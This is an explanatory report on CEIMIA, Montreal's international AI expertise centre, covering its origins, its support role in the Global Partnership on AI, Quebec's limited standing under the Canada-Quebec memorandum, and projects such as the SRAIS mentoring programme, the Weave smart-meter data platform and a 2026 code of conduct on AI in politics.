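# CEIMIA, Montreal's international AI expertise centre, and Quebec's role in the Global Partnership on AI

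## What is CEIMIA, and why was it created in Montreal?

CEIMIA (Centre d'expertise international de Montréal en intelligence artificielle) is a non-profit organisation in Montreal that sets up, finances and manages applied projects on the responsible use of artificial intelligence (AI). The governments of Canada and Quebec opened it on 15 June 2020 to support the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI, or PMIA in French). Fifteen founding members launched GPAI, a body of governments and experts, the same day. The centre appears in early English documents as ICEMAI, the International Centre of Expertise in Montréal for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence.

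Two projects from 2026 illustrate the centre's current work. In August, IVADO, a research and training consortium under the Université de Montréal, announced that four major Quebec political parties had endorsed a code of conduct on AI in politics that it had produced with CEIMIA (IVADO, 2026). In November, CEIMIA, IVADO and Future Earth Canada published a guide for public bodies that buy AI systems, with 48 practices for reducing the systems' environmental impact. IVADO (2026) credited the research and drafting to CIRAIG, a research centre attached to two Montreal universities. CEIMIA and its partners ran the project and left the writing to specialists, which is close to the role CEIMIA's founders intended.

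### The partnership behind the centre

The *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) gave GPAI the job of steering how countries develop and use AI, so that the technology respects human rights and diversity, leaves nobody out and still supports innovation and a growing economy. The founding members were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Mexico, New Zealand, South Korea, Singapore, Slovenia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. They wanted research and practical trials that would "bridge the gap between theory and practice".

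The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body in Paris, had already adopted a recommendation on AI with five principles: inclusive growth and well-being, human-centred values and fairness, transparency, robustness and safety, and accountability. A country must endorse these principles to join GPAI. Under GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022), the partnership works on applying them and leaves others to draft high-level norms. It does not work on national defence, and membership creates no legal obligations.

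Ministers from the member governments sit on a Council, which makes the final decisions. A steering committee of officials and outside experts prepares those decisions. The experts form the Multistakeholder Experts Group and divide into working groups. GPAI's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2021) put the number of experts at 100 to 150, from science, industry, civil society, trade unions, international organisations and governments. They serve as individuals, without pay, and GPAI expected each to contribute six to eight hours a month.

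A secretariat at the OECD supports the partnership's Council and steering committee, so it mostly serves governments. Separate centres, including CEIMIA, support the experts.

### From a world organisation to a support centre

Quebec's government acted first, with a plan for a larger organisation. On 21 March 2018 the provincial cabinet authorised a grant of up to C$5 million to Montréal International, a public-private non-profit that promotes the city to investors and international organisations. The grant's stated purpose, according to the decree in the Gazette officielle du Québec (2018), was to create an "Organisation mondiale de l'intelligence artificielle", a World AI Organisation, with its seat in Montreal. Members would use it to reach consensus on the norms and practices that should govern the field. *L'intelligence artificielle, les données massives et l'apprentissage profond* (Quirion,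 2018), by Quebec's chief scientist, still included the organisation in its chart of the AI ecosystem that June. In later releases the governments described the grant's purpose more loosely, as creating an international AI organisation in Montreal or attracting one to the city.

The project that went ahead began as a Canadian and French one. On 7 June 2018, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau and President Emmanuel Macron announced that they would seek to create an international panel on AI. According to CIFAR, the research organisation behind Canada's national AI strategy, a working group was to recommend how to form the panel, and other countries would be invited. The mandate followed on 6 December 2018, at a G7 conference in Montreal. According to the text published by the Prime Minister of Canada, the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence was to write reports and assessments at its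 members' request and become a global point of reference on AI research and good practice.

The Government of Canada's *International Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2019, outlines a draft structure with a steering committee, working groups and an "independent Secretariat". By September the panel had become the Global Partnership on AI, and the secretariat later went to the OECD.

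Navdeep Bains, the federal innovation minister, and Nadine Girault, Quebec's minister of international relations, announced the Montreal centre on 6 September 2019. They said they were also drafting a memorandum to give Quebec its own role within Canada's delegation. Macron confirmed the wider arrangement at a forum in Paris that October, with one centre in Montreal, another in Paris and a secretariat at the OECD, according to the French launch statement preserved in FCC Singapore's *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members*. G7 science and technology ministers agreed in May 2020 to go ahead with the partnership, partly with COVID-19 in mind, and it launched on 15 June.

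The centre's first big assignment was the inaugural meeting of GPAI's experts, planned for Montreal that December. Because of the pandemic, nobody came in person. Darpan Magazine's *PM warns of dangers of unchecked AI* describes a virtual summit, which Trudeau opened.

Quebec set out to host a world body whose members would set norms for AI, but it got CEIMIA, a support office for a partnership that leaves norms to others. The smaller role had a large advantage because thirteen governments besides Canada's, and the European Union, had joined the partnership.

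### The C$15 million

The founding pledges over five years were C$5 million from Quebec and up to C$10 million from the federal government, or at most C$15 million in total. The announcements do not quite show that this total was CEIMIA's starting budget.

In September 2019, the federal government's C$10 million was for the centre's own activities, according to Innovation, Sciences et Développement économique Canada's *Le gouvernement du Canada et le gouvernement du Québec annoncent la création* (2019). Nine months later, the same department's launch release, *Les gouvernements du Canada et du Québec et la communauté internationale s'unissent* (2020), described the money as supporting both the centre and GPAI, without giving a split. Press accounts differed even more from the 2019 announcement. BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, reported up to C$15 million for GPAI as a whole. Science|Business,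 a European research-policy outlet, reported much the same and added that the other fourteen members had yet to reveal their contributions.

C$15 million was probably the most that Canada and Quebec together promised for the venture, and an unknown part of the federal share probably went to things other than the Montreal centre. Nobody else was obliged to fund the centre. GPAI's members fund the secretariat in equal shares, but under GPAI's rules none of that money goes to the support centres. Each centre depends on funding from its home government and the project money it can raise.

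### What the centre does, and what others decide

GPAI divided its four initial themes between the two cities. The Montreal centre supported the working groups on responsible AI and on data governance, meaning the rules and institutions that determine who may collect, share and use data. It also supported a subgroup on AI and the pandemic, which was part of the responsible AI group. Yoshua Bengio, founder of the Montreal research institute Mila, was to co-chair the responsible AI group. The Paris centre, run by the French computer science institute Inria, supported the groups on the future of work and on innovation and commercialisation. Japan's institute NICT, in Tokyo, later became the third centre and works mainly on generative AI.

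Under the rules that GPAI's Council approved in November 2022, experts in a working group propose a project. The steering committee, which has up to six government and six expert seats, puts it into an annual work plan. The Executive Council, where every member government has a representative, decides whether to approve the plan. Three or more experts then lead the project. The centre supports them by arranging their meetings, contracting with outside researchers and service providers, receiving and spending contributions, and keeping the accounts. All the project leads must approve the final report, and only the working group's experts are responsible for its contents.

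A centre therefore cannot choose GPAI's themes, admit a country, appoint an expert or approve a project. GPAI also requires it to inform the governments in advance of any collaboration that involves money or other significant help, and a single member's objection stops the collaboration. Centres do administer the election of the experts' chair, and in 2021 they ran the competition for self-nominated experts, though the steering committee chose the winners and the Council confirmed them.

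Formally, CEIMIA was a project office. It probably had more influence than that, since whoever hires the contractors and manages the money has some effect on how a report turns out, but the rules give no measure of it. In 2020 the founders had promised the experts "administrative and research support", slightly more than the "operational and administrative assistance" in the 2022 rules. These arrangements lasted until July 2024, when GPAI joined its work with the OECD's.

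### Who runs it

CEIMIA is a separate legal body with its own board, and neither GPAI nor the OECD owns it. Its first executive director, on an interim basis, was Jacques Rajotte, a lawyer with more than fifteen years in international development. Montréal International's *Official launch of the International Centre of Expertise in Montréal* (2020) introduced him alongside a five-member board. The board was close to the funders, with an official from Quebec's international relations ministry, an official from the federal innovation department and a vice-president of Montréal International. The other two directors came from the AI company Element AI and from OBVIA, a Quebec-funded observatory on the effects of AI on society.

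Five years later, the governments' officials were no longer on the board. CEIMIA's *Rapport d'activités* for 2024–25 lists eight directors at 31 March 2025. John Hepburn, former head of the Canadian research-funding organisation Mitacs, was president. Other directors came from a privacy and AI governance association, Duke University, the software company ServiceNow, the start-up programme Creative Destruction Lab, the AI safety organisation LoiZéro and the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention. Lyse Langlois of OBVIA was the only director remaining from 2020.

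CEIMIA, a non-profit, also had 18 member organisations at that date, which are separate from GPAI's member countries. Its members come from the public, semi-public, private and academic sectors, and include international and civil society organisations.

CEIMIA's *Team and careers* page now lists seven directors. Valérie Bécaert, Lee Tiedrich and Sonia Sennik have since left the board, and Seydina Moussa Ndiaye, of Senegal's Cheikh Hamidou Kane Digital University, and Eric Pretty, of ServiceNow, have joined. Hepburn is still president. CEIMIA has a staff of ten, including the executive director, Sophie Fallaha, who still held the post in November 2026.

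### Why Montreal

The founding documents give more than one motive, and the order in which the motives appear is informative. Quebec's 2018 decree first cites Montréal International's mandate to attract and keep international organisations, then the government's wish to confirm Montreal as an international centre for AI by hosting the new body, and finally the need for norms. The cabinet relied for legal authority on the international relations minister's duty to encourage international organisations to settle in Quebec.

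Bringing international organisations to Montreal was a policy in its own right, and AI was one of the subjects it covered. On the day it approved the AI money, the cabinet also granted the same agency up to C$4 million to create a non-profit that would build a French-speaking network for the rights of lesbian, gay, bisexual and trans people. Both decrees appeared in the same issue of the Gazette officielle du Québec. Montréal International's *New measures to expand international talent pool* (2018) quotes its president at the time, Hubert Bolduc, who welcomed the AI money. He said the new body would reinforce "Montréal's status as a global AI hub" and join 65 other international organisations in the city. By the agency's count, only New York and Washington had more in North America.

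Responsible AI was also an early goal. In 2018, a committee advising Quebec on its AI industry recommended an international hub of expertise on responsible AI and its effects on society, alongside goals for talent and business adoption. From 2019 onwards, ethics and human rights come first in the joint announcements, and Montreal received responsible AI and data governance as its themes.

Commercialisation is the odd one among the centre's tasks. In the 2019 announcement, the ministers asked the centre to analyse measures to strengthen Canada's capacity to commercialise and adopt AI. In 2020, according to the English text that appears as Mila's *The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence officially launched*, the centre was to work with Canadian advisory bodies "to strengthen innovation and the commercialization of AI technologies". But GPAI had given its commercialisation theme to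 Paris, so the task makes sense only as an extra domestic assignment from the two governments funding the centre. The rest of the 2019 release has a similar domestic focus, with five of its eight background facts about the strength of AI in Canada or Montreal, including the city's 91,000 skilled technology workers.

Each government also had a diplomatic interest. Girault said in 2019 that the agreement would position Quebec's expertise internationally and increase its influence. In 2020, Ottawa presented GPAI as proof of its commitment to multilateral cooperation, which was part of its platform for a seat on the United Nations Security Council.

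Commercialisation was the least prominent of these aims in the centre's own plans. CEIMIA's first strategic plan, adopted in 2021, had five objectives: carrying out applied projects, promoting the Quebec and Canadian AI ecosystems, finding new ways to collaborate and raise money, including low- and middle-income countries, and building the centre's reputation at home and abroad.

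## What standing does Quebec have in GPAI, and how has it used it?

Canada is a member of GPAI, and Quebec participates as part of Canada's representation under the Canada-Quebec memorandum. Quebec is not itself a member, and no province or other part of a federation was among the founding members.

### Why a province has a foreign policy

Canada's constitution divides powers between the federal government and the provinces. In 1937 the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council in London, then Canada's final court of appeal, ruled that Ottawa could sign treaties but that putting them into effect had to respect this division. In 1965 Paul Gérin-Lajoie, Quebec's deputy premier and education minister, told the foreign consuls in Montreal that Quebec's jurisdiction at home was also its jurisdiction abroad. Every Quebec government since has worked from this doctrine. The Ministère des Relations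 internationales et de la Francophonie's *Politique internationale du Québec* (2026) calls the speech the political expression of the law in force. That is a generous reading, because the ruling concerned who carries treaties out and left the signing to Ottawa.

Artificial intelligence fits the doctrine only in part, because it affects education, health and culture, which are mostly provincial matters, as well as trade and telecommunications, which are mostly federal. Under its 2026 policy, Quebec now intends to speak on any international question that affects its prosperity, its culture and language or the protection of its territory, even outside its own jurisdiction. But the policy came nearly seven years after the memorandum, and it binds neither Ottawa nor GPAI.

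### The memorandum

When the two governments announced the Montreal centre on 6 September 2019, Girault spoke of Quebec's special status within GPAI. The joint release from Innovation, Sciences et Développement économique Canada described a more limited "particular role" for Quebec within Canada's representation. Quebec's cabinet approved the memorandum five days later. The Gazette officielle du Québec's *Décret 959-2019* (2019) is closer to the release, since it gives the memorandum's aim as establishing Quebec's role within Canada's work in GPAI.

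The decree does not reproduce the memorandum, but Bains and Girault made it public on 15 June 2020, and Innovation, Sciences et Développement économique Canada described its main terms that day. Within Canada's representation, Quebec may put forward scientific perspectives and recommend experts for GPAI's working groups. It may also take part in GPAI's activities. The department gave the first two as examples, so Quebec may have other rights, but it mentioned no vote, veto or separate seat.

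The governments left some details to an administrative arrangement, which was to cover costs, the reimbursement of services and the number of Quebec representatives on GPAI's groups and bodies, according to the Gazette officielle du Québec. Under Quebec law, an agreement with another Canadian government is valid only if the cabinet approves it and the minister responsible for Canadian relations signs it. The cabinet exempted the arrangement from this rule because it would have little effect on relations between the governments.

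The number of representatives matters more than costs and reimbursements, which are administrative details, because it largely determines how substantial Quebec's participation is. However, the decree's wording implies that Quebec would have some representatives on those bodies, which is more than the 2020 release promised.

### How it compares with the UNESCO agreement

The two governments said that they had modelled the memorandum on their 2006 agreement about UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. The 2006 agreement, as published by the Gouvernement du Québec, aims to establish Quebec's role within the work of UNESCO. The GPAI memorandum uses the same phrase but places that role "within Canada's work".

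The clause on the administrative arrangement also changed. In the 2006 UNESCO agreement, it covered costs, reimbursement and other such considerations. In 2019, the number of representatives replaced those other considerations. The UNESCO agreement did not need to leave that number for later, because its main text already settled Quebec's presence.

| Subject | UNESCO agreement (2006) | GPAI memorandum, as the governments described it | GPAI version |
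|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent post (clauses 1.1 to 1.4) | A Quebec representative in Canada's Paris delegation, with the rank of counsellor | None mentioned | Weaker |
| Documents (1.5) | Canada immediately shares all official UNESCO documents | Not mentioned | Unclear |
| Delegations (2.1) | Full representation in every Canadian delegation, whenever Quebec wishes | Participation in activities, with numbers left to the arrangement | Weaker |
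| Speaking (2.3) | Quebec may add to Canada's position and make its own voice heard | Quebec may put forward scientific perspectives | Weaker |
| Votes and negotiations (3.1) | The governments consult, and Ottawa explains itself in writing if they disagree and Quebec asks | Not mentioned | Unclear |
| Experts (3.2) | Quebec consults its experts and passes on the results | Quebec recommends experts for working groups | Equal or stronger |
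| Changes and termination (4.1) | Only with the signatories' consent | Not mentioned | Unclear |

Quebec is not independent at UNESCO either. Its representative reports to Quebec's international relations ministry but works under the general direction of Canada's ambassador, and its delegates at conferences work under the head of the Canadian delegation. But Quebec does have a guaranteed place there. According to the Ministère des Relations internationales et de la Francophonie's *Rapport annuel de gestion 2024-2025* (2025), Quebec had 34 offices in 19 countries at 31 March 2025. The report lists Catherine Cano as Quebec's representative at UNESCO and lists nobody at GPAI.

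Part of the gap comes from how the two organisations work. Countries keep permanent delegations at UNESCO, where they negotiate conventions. GPAI's members take on no treaty obligations, so a right to be consulted before each vote would matter less there. The right to recommend experts matters more, because experts propose and lead GPAI's projects.

The loss on speaking rights is harder to dismiss. A province that may "make its own voice heard" can take a political position, which goes beyond offering scientific perspectives, as a university could.

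The governments also justified the two agreements differently. The 2006 preamble cites Quebec's French language, unique culture and areas of jurisdiction, while in 2020 the governments cited the strength of Quebec's AI sector. No other province could cite language and culture in the same way, but Ontario or Alberta could cite its AI sector. In both joint releases, the governments promised to involve the other provinces and territories, but mentioned no agreement with any of them.

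It is unclear whether the memorandum survived GPAI's 2024 merger with the OECD's AI work. The memorandum is a contract between two Canadian governments, so a change in GPAI's organisation would not end it automatically, but the governments wrote it for the original partnership's groups and bodies. CEIMIA's 2024–25 activity report describes the merger without mentioning the memorandum or a role for Quebec's government in the new structure.

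### What Quebec has done with its place

Quebec first used GPAI for diplomacy on 25 June 2020, ten days after the launch, when Girault met virtually with Cédric O, France's secretary of state for digital affairs. They discussed how the Montreal and Paris centres could cooperate, according to the Cabinet de la ministre des Relations internationales et de la Francophonie's *Le Québec et la France, partenaires stratégiques en intelligence artificielle* (2020). O called Quebec's participation "within the Canadian representation" very valuable, accurately describing Quebec's status.

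The most concrete item at the meeting was a three-year agreement between Université Laval, the École normale supérieure in Paris and the Abeona foundation to create a visiting chair in AI and social justice, though the agreement had little to do with GPAI. Girault also mentioned that Quebec had observer status in a G7 taskforce, a forum separate from GPAI.

The memorandum gave Quebec and France another subject to discuss, but Quebec could probably have held this meeting without it. Quebec signed an education agreement with France in 1965, and the premiers of Quebec and France hold regular summits. Ottawa itself noted in 2020 that GPAI's creation was in line with a roadmap from the twentieth summit.

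Since then, most of the activity on record has been CEIMIA's. The centre organised a Canadian trade and research delegation to GPAI's 2022 summit in Tokyo, where members met their Japanese counterparts. CEIMIA's report gives the delegation's size as 16 organisations in one chapter and 14 in another, but 14 is the safer figure because that chapter lists them all by name. The delegation included Mila and IVADO from Montreal and the Vector Institute from Toronto, and most of the others were companies.

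CEIMIA also organised nine sessions at the Tokyo summit, seven in New Delhi in 2023 and more than 25 in Belgrade in 2024. The Belgrade summit drew more than 1,200 participants, with representatives of over 40 countries. Session organisers have some say over who speaks and which projects get attention, but CEIMIA organised them as GPAI's support centre, not as Quebec's delegate.

A GPAI workshop in Paris in May 2024 is one of the few events for which there is a count of officials. CEIMIA chaired it jointly with the Paris centre, and governments and experts spent two days turning shared problems into project plans. By CEIMIA's count, 59 government representatives came, four of them from the Canadian and Quebec governments combined. One of the 30 or so GPAI experts was from Quebec. (CEIMIA also gives 59 officials for an earlier workshop in Montreal, so one of the totals may be a copying error.)

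Quebec is far more prominent at ALL IN than in GPAI. ALL IN is an annual AI conference in Montreal that CEIMIA founded with Mila and Scale AI, a federally funded industry group. The first edition, in September 2023, had more than 2,300 participants, and the second had more than 4,000. CEIMIA ran the responsible AI programme at both, and 36 of the 44 Canadian speakers in its 15 sessions (82 per cent) were from Quebec. This promotes local experts well, and foreign delegations attend, but ALL IN is not a GPAI body, so Quebec needs no standing in GPAI to benefit from it.

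In February 2025 CEIMIA went to Paris for the AI Action Summit as part of the Canadian delegation. The eight other delegates CEIMIA names came from research organisations, universities and companies, and none represented Quebec's government. CEIMIA attended a reception given by Canada's ambassador and held planning sessions with Quebec's delegation in the city. These sessions are the clearest recent sign of contact between the centre and Quebec's diplomats, although CEIMIA reports no decisions from them. They did not depend on the memorandum, since CEIMIA's activity report for 2023–24 lists direct dealings with governments in Quebec, in Canada and abroad as part of its mission (CEIMIA, 2025).

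### A worked example: finding French-language culture online

One CEIMIA project, on "discoverability", follows Quebec policy closely. The term covers whether a song, film or book is available online and whether people come across it without looking for it. A Quebec singer may be on every streaming service and still have few listeners if their recommendation systems rarely suggest her.

The culture ministries of Quebec and France already had a joint project on the problem under way when Girault and O met in June 2020, before CEIMIA took it up. The two governments published a joint strategy that year and renewed it in 2025. The project builds on the strategy of Quebec's culture ministry and aims to use AI and local expertise to make the province's French-language culture easier to find.

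The main technical result is a set of indicators that measure discoverability inside a streaming platform's recommendation system. Social scientists and engineers tend to define discoverability differently, and the indicators give them a shared mathematical definition. A platform or regulator could at least use them to check whether a change to the system makes French-language works more or less likely to reach listeners. The project also produced an analysis of Quebec and Canadian law on discoverability and a series of papers on generative AI and the platforms' changing business practices. CEIMIA lists C$200,000 in funding for the project, without naming the funder, and planned a final report for December 2025.

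The indicators measure the problem but do not fix it, because the platforms control their recommendation systems. CEIMIA names no platform that has adopted the indicators. The centre presented the project to about 80 people at MTL connecte, a Montreal digital conference, and described Quebec's national library as a potential partner.

The project does show Quebec's government setting a priority that its AI centre then worked on. Quebec's claim to act abroad is also strongest in culture. It campaigned for UNESCO's 2005 convention on the diversity of cultural expressions, which CEIMIA cites as a reason for the project. But this shows the government's influence on a Montreal organisation. CEIMIA's account of the project does not mention GPAI, and a project on Quebec's own culture that built on a Quebec strategy did not need GPAI's approval or a memorandum with Ottawa.

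### Telling Quebec's influence from Canada's

By CEIMIA's count, 14 Canadians have become GPAI experts since 2020, by appointment or election, and seven of them are from Quebec. That is a large share for a province with a little over a fifth of Canada's population, but Montreal is one of the country's main AI centres, and these experts could have been chosen without any recommendation from Quebec's government. Ottawa would have known of Yoshua Bengio, for example, without one. GPAI's experts also serve as individuals, so a McGill professor in a working group speaks for neither government.

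Clear evidence of Quebec's influence would be a case where the province recommended someone Ottawa had not planned to put forward, and that person then changed a project's direction. Finding such a case would require the list of Quebec's recommendations and the names of its representatives at GPAI meetings. CEIMIA's count includes everyone from Quebec, regardless of who put them forward.

Disagreements between the two governments would be even more useful, since Quebec's influence is easiest to see when it wants something Ottawa does not. At UNESCO, Quebec can ask for a written explanation, which leaves a record. The governments described nothing similar for GPAI, so any disagreements there may have left no record. If they agreed on everything, Quebec's contribution can't be distinguished from Canada's.

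CEIMIA's work is also hard to attribute to Quebec or Canada alone. Both governments paid to set it up, and it describes itself as a Canadian voice in some places and as a hub of both governments' diplomacy in others.

Quebec's recent AI work with UNESCO is much easier to trace. On 27 February 2026, the province began applying UNESCO's method for assessing how ready a country is to govern AI, which combines a questionnaire of more than 120 questions with public consultations. Countries normally do these assessments, and Quebec is one of the first sub-national governments to try one, after Flanders. Obvia's *Faire le point sur l'intégration responsable de l'IA au Québec* (2026) credits this partly to the province's permanent representation in Paris. Obvia is not a neutral judge, since Quebec's international relations ministry commissioned it to run the assessment. UNESCO planned to publish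 the resulting report on Quebec in autumn 2026. CEIMIA's director, Sophie Fallaha, has one of the 17 seats on the steering committee.

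## What have CEIMIA's projects produced?

CEIMIA's projects have mostly produced guidance on how to use AI responsibly, including reports, checklists, training and mentoring. A few projects built something, such as a public store of British electricity data. CEIMIA counts 87 outputs between 2021 and March 2025, 35 of them in the final year, but their effects are much harder to document.

### How a project runs

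GPAI's experts propose and steer the partnership's projects, often after a workshop with government officials, while CEIMIA's staff manage them. The centre provides seed money and looks for a sponsor, such as a government or a foundation, to add more funding. The intended users are mostly governments and teams that build AI systems. CEIMIA also runs its own projects outside GPAI with partners such as IVADO.

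The Montreal, Paris and Tokyo centres now describe their joint work as a four-stage cycle. The OECD's *About the Centres of the GPAI Expert Community* lists the stages as a workshop, a "lab" for exploratory research, an "incubator" where governments and sponsors pilot promising ideas, and an "academy" that turns the results into training.

### One team's path through SRAIS

CEIMIA's director calls Scaling Responsible AI Solutions (SRAIS) a cornerstone of the centre's work. The programme gives expert mentors to teams that want to expand an existing AI system to more users or countries. A system that works well where its developers built it can fail elsewhere. *Scaling Responsible AI Solutions* (Howson, 2024) gives the example of a weather model trained on one region's records, which would be inaccurate in a region with a different climate. New countries also bring new laws, languages and social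 norms. Howson wrote under contract to CEIMIA, so this is the programme's own account.

In 2024, 11 teams applied to a global track and 31 to an African one. Applicants needed a system that had reached at least the pilot stage. The project leads and a group of mentors chose eight teams for the global track, five of them Polish, and 13 for the African track.

Another of the eight came from the state government of Jalisco, Mexico. It was developing software to detect diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina that can blind people with diabetes and has no early symptoms. About 500,000 people in Jalisco need a check every year, and the state has only about fifty retina specialists. The software examines photographs of the retina and picks out the patients who should see a specialist.

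Before it applied, the team had already run a pilot in three clinics, where the software made a preliminary diagnosis and ophthalmologists verified it. According to *Implementation of artificial intelligence to improve diabetic retinopathy care*, a case study of the pilot, this made it possible to diagnose and refer patients within one to two days. In *Presenting the Global Top 100 outstanding projects* (2023), IRCAI, a research centre under UNESCO's auspices, rated the project and nine others "outstanding".

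Mentoring ran from June to November 2024, with six formal sessions. In the early sessions the mentors helped each team choose its most pressing problem. The team then wrote a plan for solving it, with steps, a timeline and measures of progress. The Jalisco team's three mentors set these priorities:

- checking that a model trained mainly on worldwide data suited local patients
- planning how to store and share patient data securely over the long term
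- fitting the software into clinicians' existing routines

As they worked on these, the team and its mentors found further gaps. Clinicians needed to understand how the system reached a result, and the system needed to let people dispute its decisions and let specialists send feedback. The mentors also encouraged the team to assess the system's environmental impact, including its energy use.

In August 2025, the team published *Design and Validation of a Responsible Artificial Intelligence-based System for the Referral* (Moya-Sánchez, Sánchez-Perez and colleagues, 2025), which compared the redesigned software with EyeArt, a commercial system approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. They used photographs of 1,046 patients that the three clinics had taken in 2021 and 2022. Of the 797 patients whose photographs were all clear enough to grade, 54 needed a referral. The Jalisco system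 found 49 of them and EyeArt found 53. But EyeArt flagged 181 of the 743 patients who did not need a referral, and the Jalisco system flagged 28.

Neither system is clearly better. The Jalisco system made 153 fewer unnecessary referrals than EyeArt among about 800 patients, a large reduction for a state with fifty specialists. But EyeArt missed only one patient who needed a specialist, while the Jalisco system missed five, and those patients could lose their sight. The team can adjust the Jalisco system's threshold to catch more cases, though this would also produce more false alarms.

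Moya-Sánchez and colleagues also concluded that the software treats groups of patients equally. Referral rates were similar for men and women, and for younger and older patients, but the software was about 15 percentage points better at finding serious disease in patients under 60 than in older ones. That gap could be due to chance, since there were only 54 serious cases, but it should be checked in a larger test.

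Several features of the system match the mentors' advice. Heat maps show which parts of a photograph influenced the result, and specialists who use the online test version can suggest a different grade. The team lists environmental responsibility among the principles it addressed, but gives no figure for energy use. It thanks the GPAI programme for "valuable feedback".

The mentoring probably helped, but it is impossible to tell how much, because the team also submitted its work to conferences, journals and other reviewers, and did not compare the system with the version from before the mentoring. One co-author, Ulises Cortés, was a GPAI expert who supported SRAIS. The team has released its code, but the paper reports a test on past patients, not routine use in clinics.

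Other teams ended with less developed plans. Migam, a Polish company, was building an avatar that translates into sign language and needed videos of people signing. Some of those people had never properly agreed to this use, so Migam plans to reduce each video to a moving skeleton of joints and lines before training the model. The Indian company AgentAnalytics.AI had a platform but no defined uses for it, so its mentors could examine only part of the problem. They also couldn't evaluate how the system explains its results, because the company was patenting the method.

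GPAI experts were to check, after the teams finished the programme, whether they had carried out their plans. Those checks would be better evidence of SRAIS's value than the plans. According to the OECD, the programme has continued, with a call for a third global cohort in 2025 and more activities planned for 2026.

### The African track and what followed

Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC), a federal body that funds research in developing countries, paid for the African track. The thirteen teams came from seven countries and worked on subjects such as crop disease, HIV testing and conflicts between people and wildlife.

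One team of engineering students in Cameroon wanted to reduce the water that tomato crops need. They had no local farm data, and data from Australia or Morocco was of little use because crops there have different requirements. Howson reports that the mentors got them to narrow the project's aim and adapt the tool to local farmers. The students then planned to ask Cameroon's agriculture ministry and its agricultural research institute for open access to public data.

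CEIMIA and its partners also trained 40 African mentors in a ten-hour course between April and June 2024. The modules covered the SRAIS tools, AI governance in Africa, assessing AI systems, and gender equality and inclusion. About 20 of the mentors now lead the initiative with IDRC and the African Centre for Technology Studies, according to CEIMIA, which provides technical support under a signed agreement. This handover may last longer than any single team's project because the mentoring no longer depends on experts from elsewhere.

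The programme also shaped CEIMIA's Africa strategy, which the centre released in Montreal on 12 September 2024. Over five years, CEIMIA plans to mentor AI teams, help African Union states write national AI strategies, train local experts and communities, and do applied research. The document had nearly 300 downloads when the centre published its 2024–25 report.

As part of the training work, CEIMIA and the University of Yaoundé II in Cameroon planned a multidisciplinary laboratory for responsible AI. IDRC supported a feasibility study, and the partners scheduled a three-day workshop for April 2025 to discuss the idea. The director's introduction to CEIMIA's report lists the laboratory's launch among the year's achievements, but the chapter on Africa calls it a "future" laboratory. The chapter has more detail and is probably right, which would mean that the laboratory was still a plan in spring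 2025.

### Tools for governments and researchers

Governments hold a lot of data that could help developers build better AI systems, but legal uncertainty, incompatible technology and closed-off departments make it hard to share. The first phase of CEIMIA's project on this problem mapped what data governments have and how they share it, and the second produced a roadmap for public bodies. Under the roadmap, an agency first assesses whether there is a good opportunity to share data, then chooses a suitable way to share it and sets up a structure to govern the sharing, including privacy protection. The roadmap comes with checklists, case-study templates and annexes on law and technical standards.

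Three governments piloted the roadmap: Jigawa State in Nigeria, Türkiye's Digital Transformation Office and Uruguay's e-government agency, AGESIC. CEIMIA says the pilots led to improvements and showed that the roadmap can adapt to different settings. Its activity report does not describe the improvements or name any data the governments shared as a result. The pilots therefore show that very different administrations were willing to try the roadmap, but they provide little evidence about whether it works. The centres planned workshops on the roadmap for GPAI members in 2026.

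Singapore paid C$1.5 million for a project on privacy-enhancing technologies, which let organisations use sensitive data together while limiting what each can see. CEIMIA's *Rapport d'activité* for 2023–24 lists a first technical demonstration among the year's deliveries. The centre describes it as the first demonstration of this technology by an international, multilateral collaboration. That claim is about who took part, not how well the technology protected the data or how useful the data remained.

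Weave, the most tangible of the tools, is an open platform for data from smart meters, which automatically record a household's electricity use. CEIMIA developed it with the Centre for AI and Climate, using more than £1.2 million from the British government. The companies that run Britain's local electricity networks supply the data, and Weave puts it in a form that researchers can find and use to study local patterns of demand. This research could help network operators manage the grid and rely less on fossil fuels.

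By CEIMIA's count, the platform holds more than two billion rows of data from over two million homes, and people in more than 40 countries have downloaded some of it. Hackathon participants at Columbia University and the British prime minister's office also used it. These downloads and hackathons are good evidence that people want the data. Lower emissions would be a much bigger result, and CEIMIA presents them as a long-term aim.

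The gender-equality project with Mila consulted more than 200 people from over 50 countries and produced a report with 14 recommendations for governments and institutions. A companion guide explains how to put them into practice in stages. Mila hosted the launch on 26 November 2024, with more than 100 participants. These figures do not show whether any government changed a policy because of the project.

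### The 2026 projects in Quebec

On 24 August 2026, six weeks before Quebec's general election, four parties in the National Assembly endorsed the code of conduct on AI in politics from IVADO and CEIMIA. They were the Coalition avenir Québec, the Quebec Liberal Party, the Parti Québécois and Québec solidaire. The code has four principles: transparency, responsible use, security and governance, and awareness and prevention. Three professors from the Université de Montréal and Université Laval directed the work on it. A party that endorses the code promises, among other things, not to use AI to make or spread content likely to mislead voters.

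The parties described their commitment in different ways. The CAQ's director, Brigitte Legault, said that the party had committed to "not using artificial intelligence during the election campaign". Ruba Ghazal of Québec solidaire said that all the parties had agreed not to use AI for electoral purposes. But the code, as IVADO describes it, calls for transparent and responsible use, which implies that parties will use AI for something. The Liberal leader, Charles Milliard, spoke of embracing AI's opportunities, and the Parti Québécois promised to respect the code.

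Whether a party kept its word depends on what it promised. A Liberal campaign that used AI to draft a leaflet and labelled it would comply with the code, while a CAQ campaign that did the same would break the CAQ's own promise. IVADO and CEIMIA offered the parties training and practical tools, including a guide from Université Laval on labelling AI content. The endorsements show, in the parties' own words, that they adopted a CEIMIA product, but the statements date from before the campaign and so cannot show how the parties behaved during it.

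The guide to buying AI with less environmental harm followed on 18 November. It is mainly for purchasing staff in public bodies, and its 48 practices fall into six steps:

1. Define the need for AI, and question it.
2. Set up responsible governance.
3. Anticipate the system's possible impacts.
4. Prepare the specifications.
5. Train staff in how to use the system.
6. Measure and disclose its performance.

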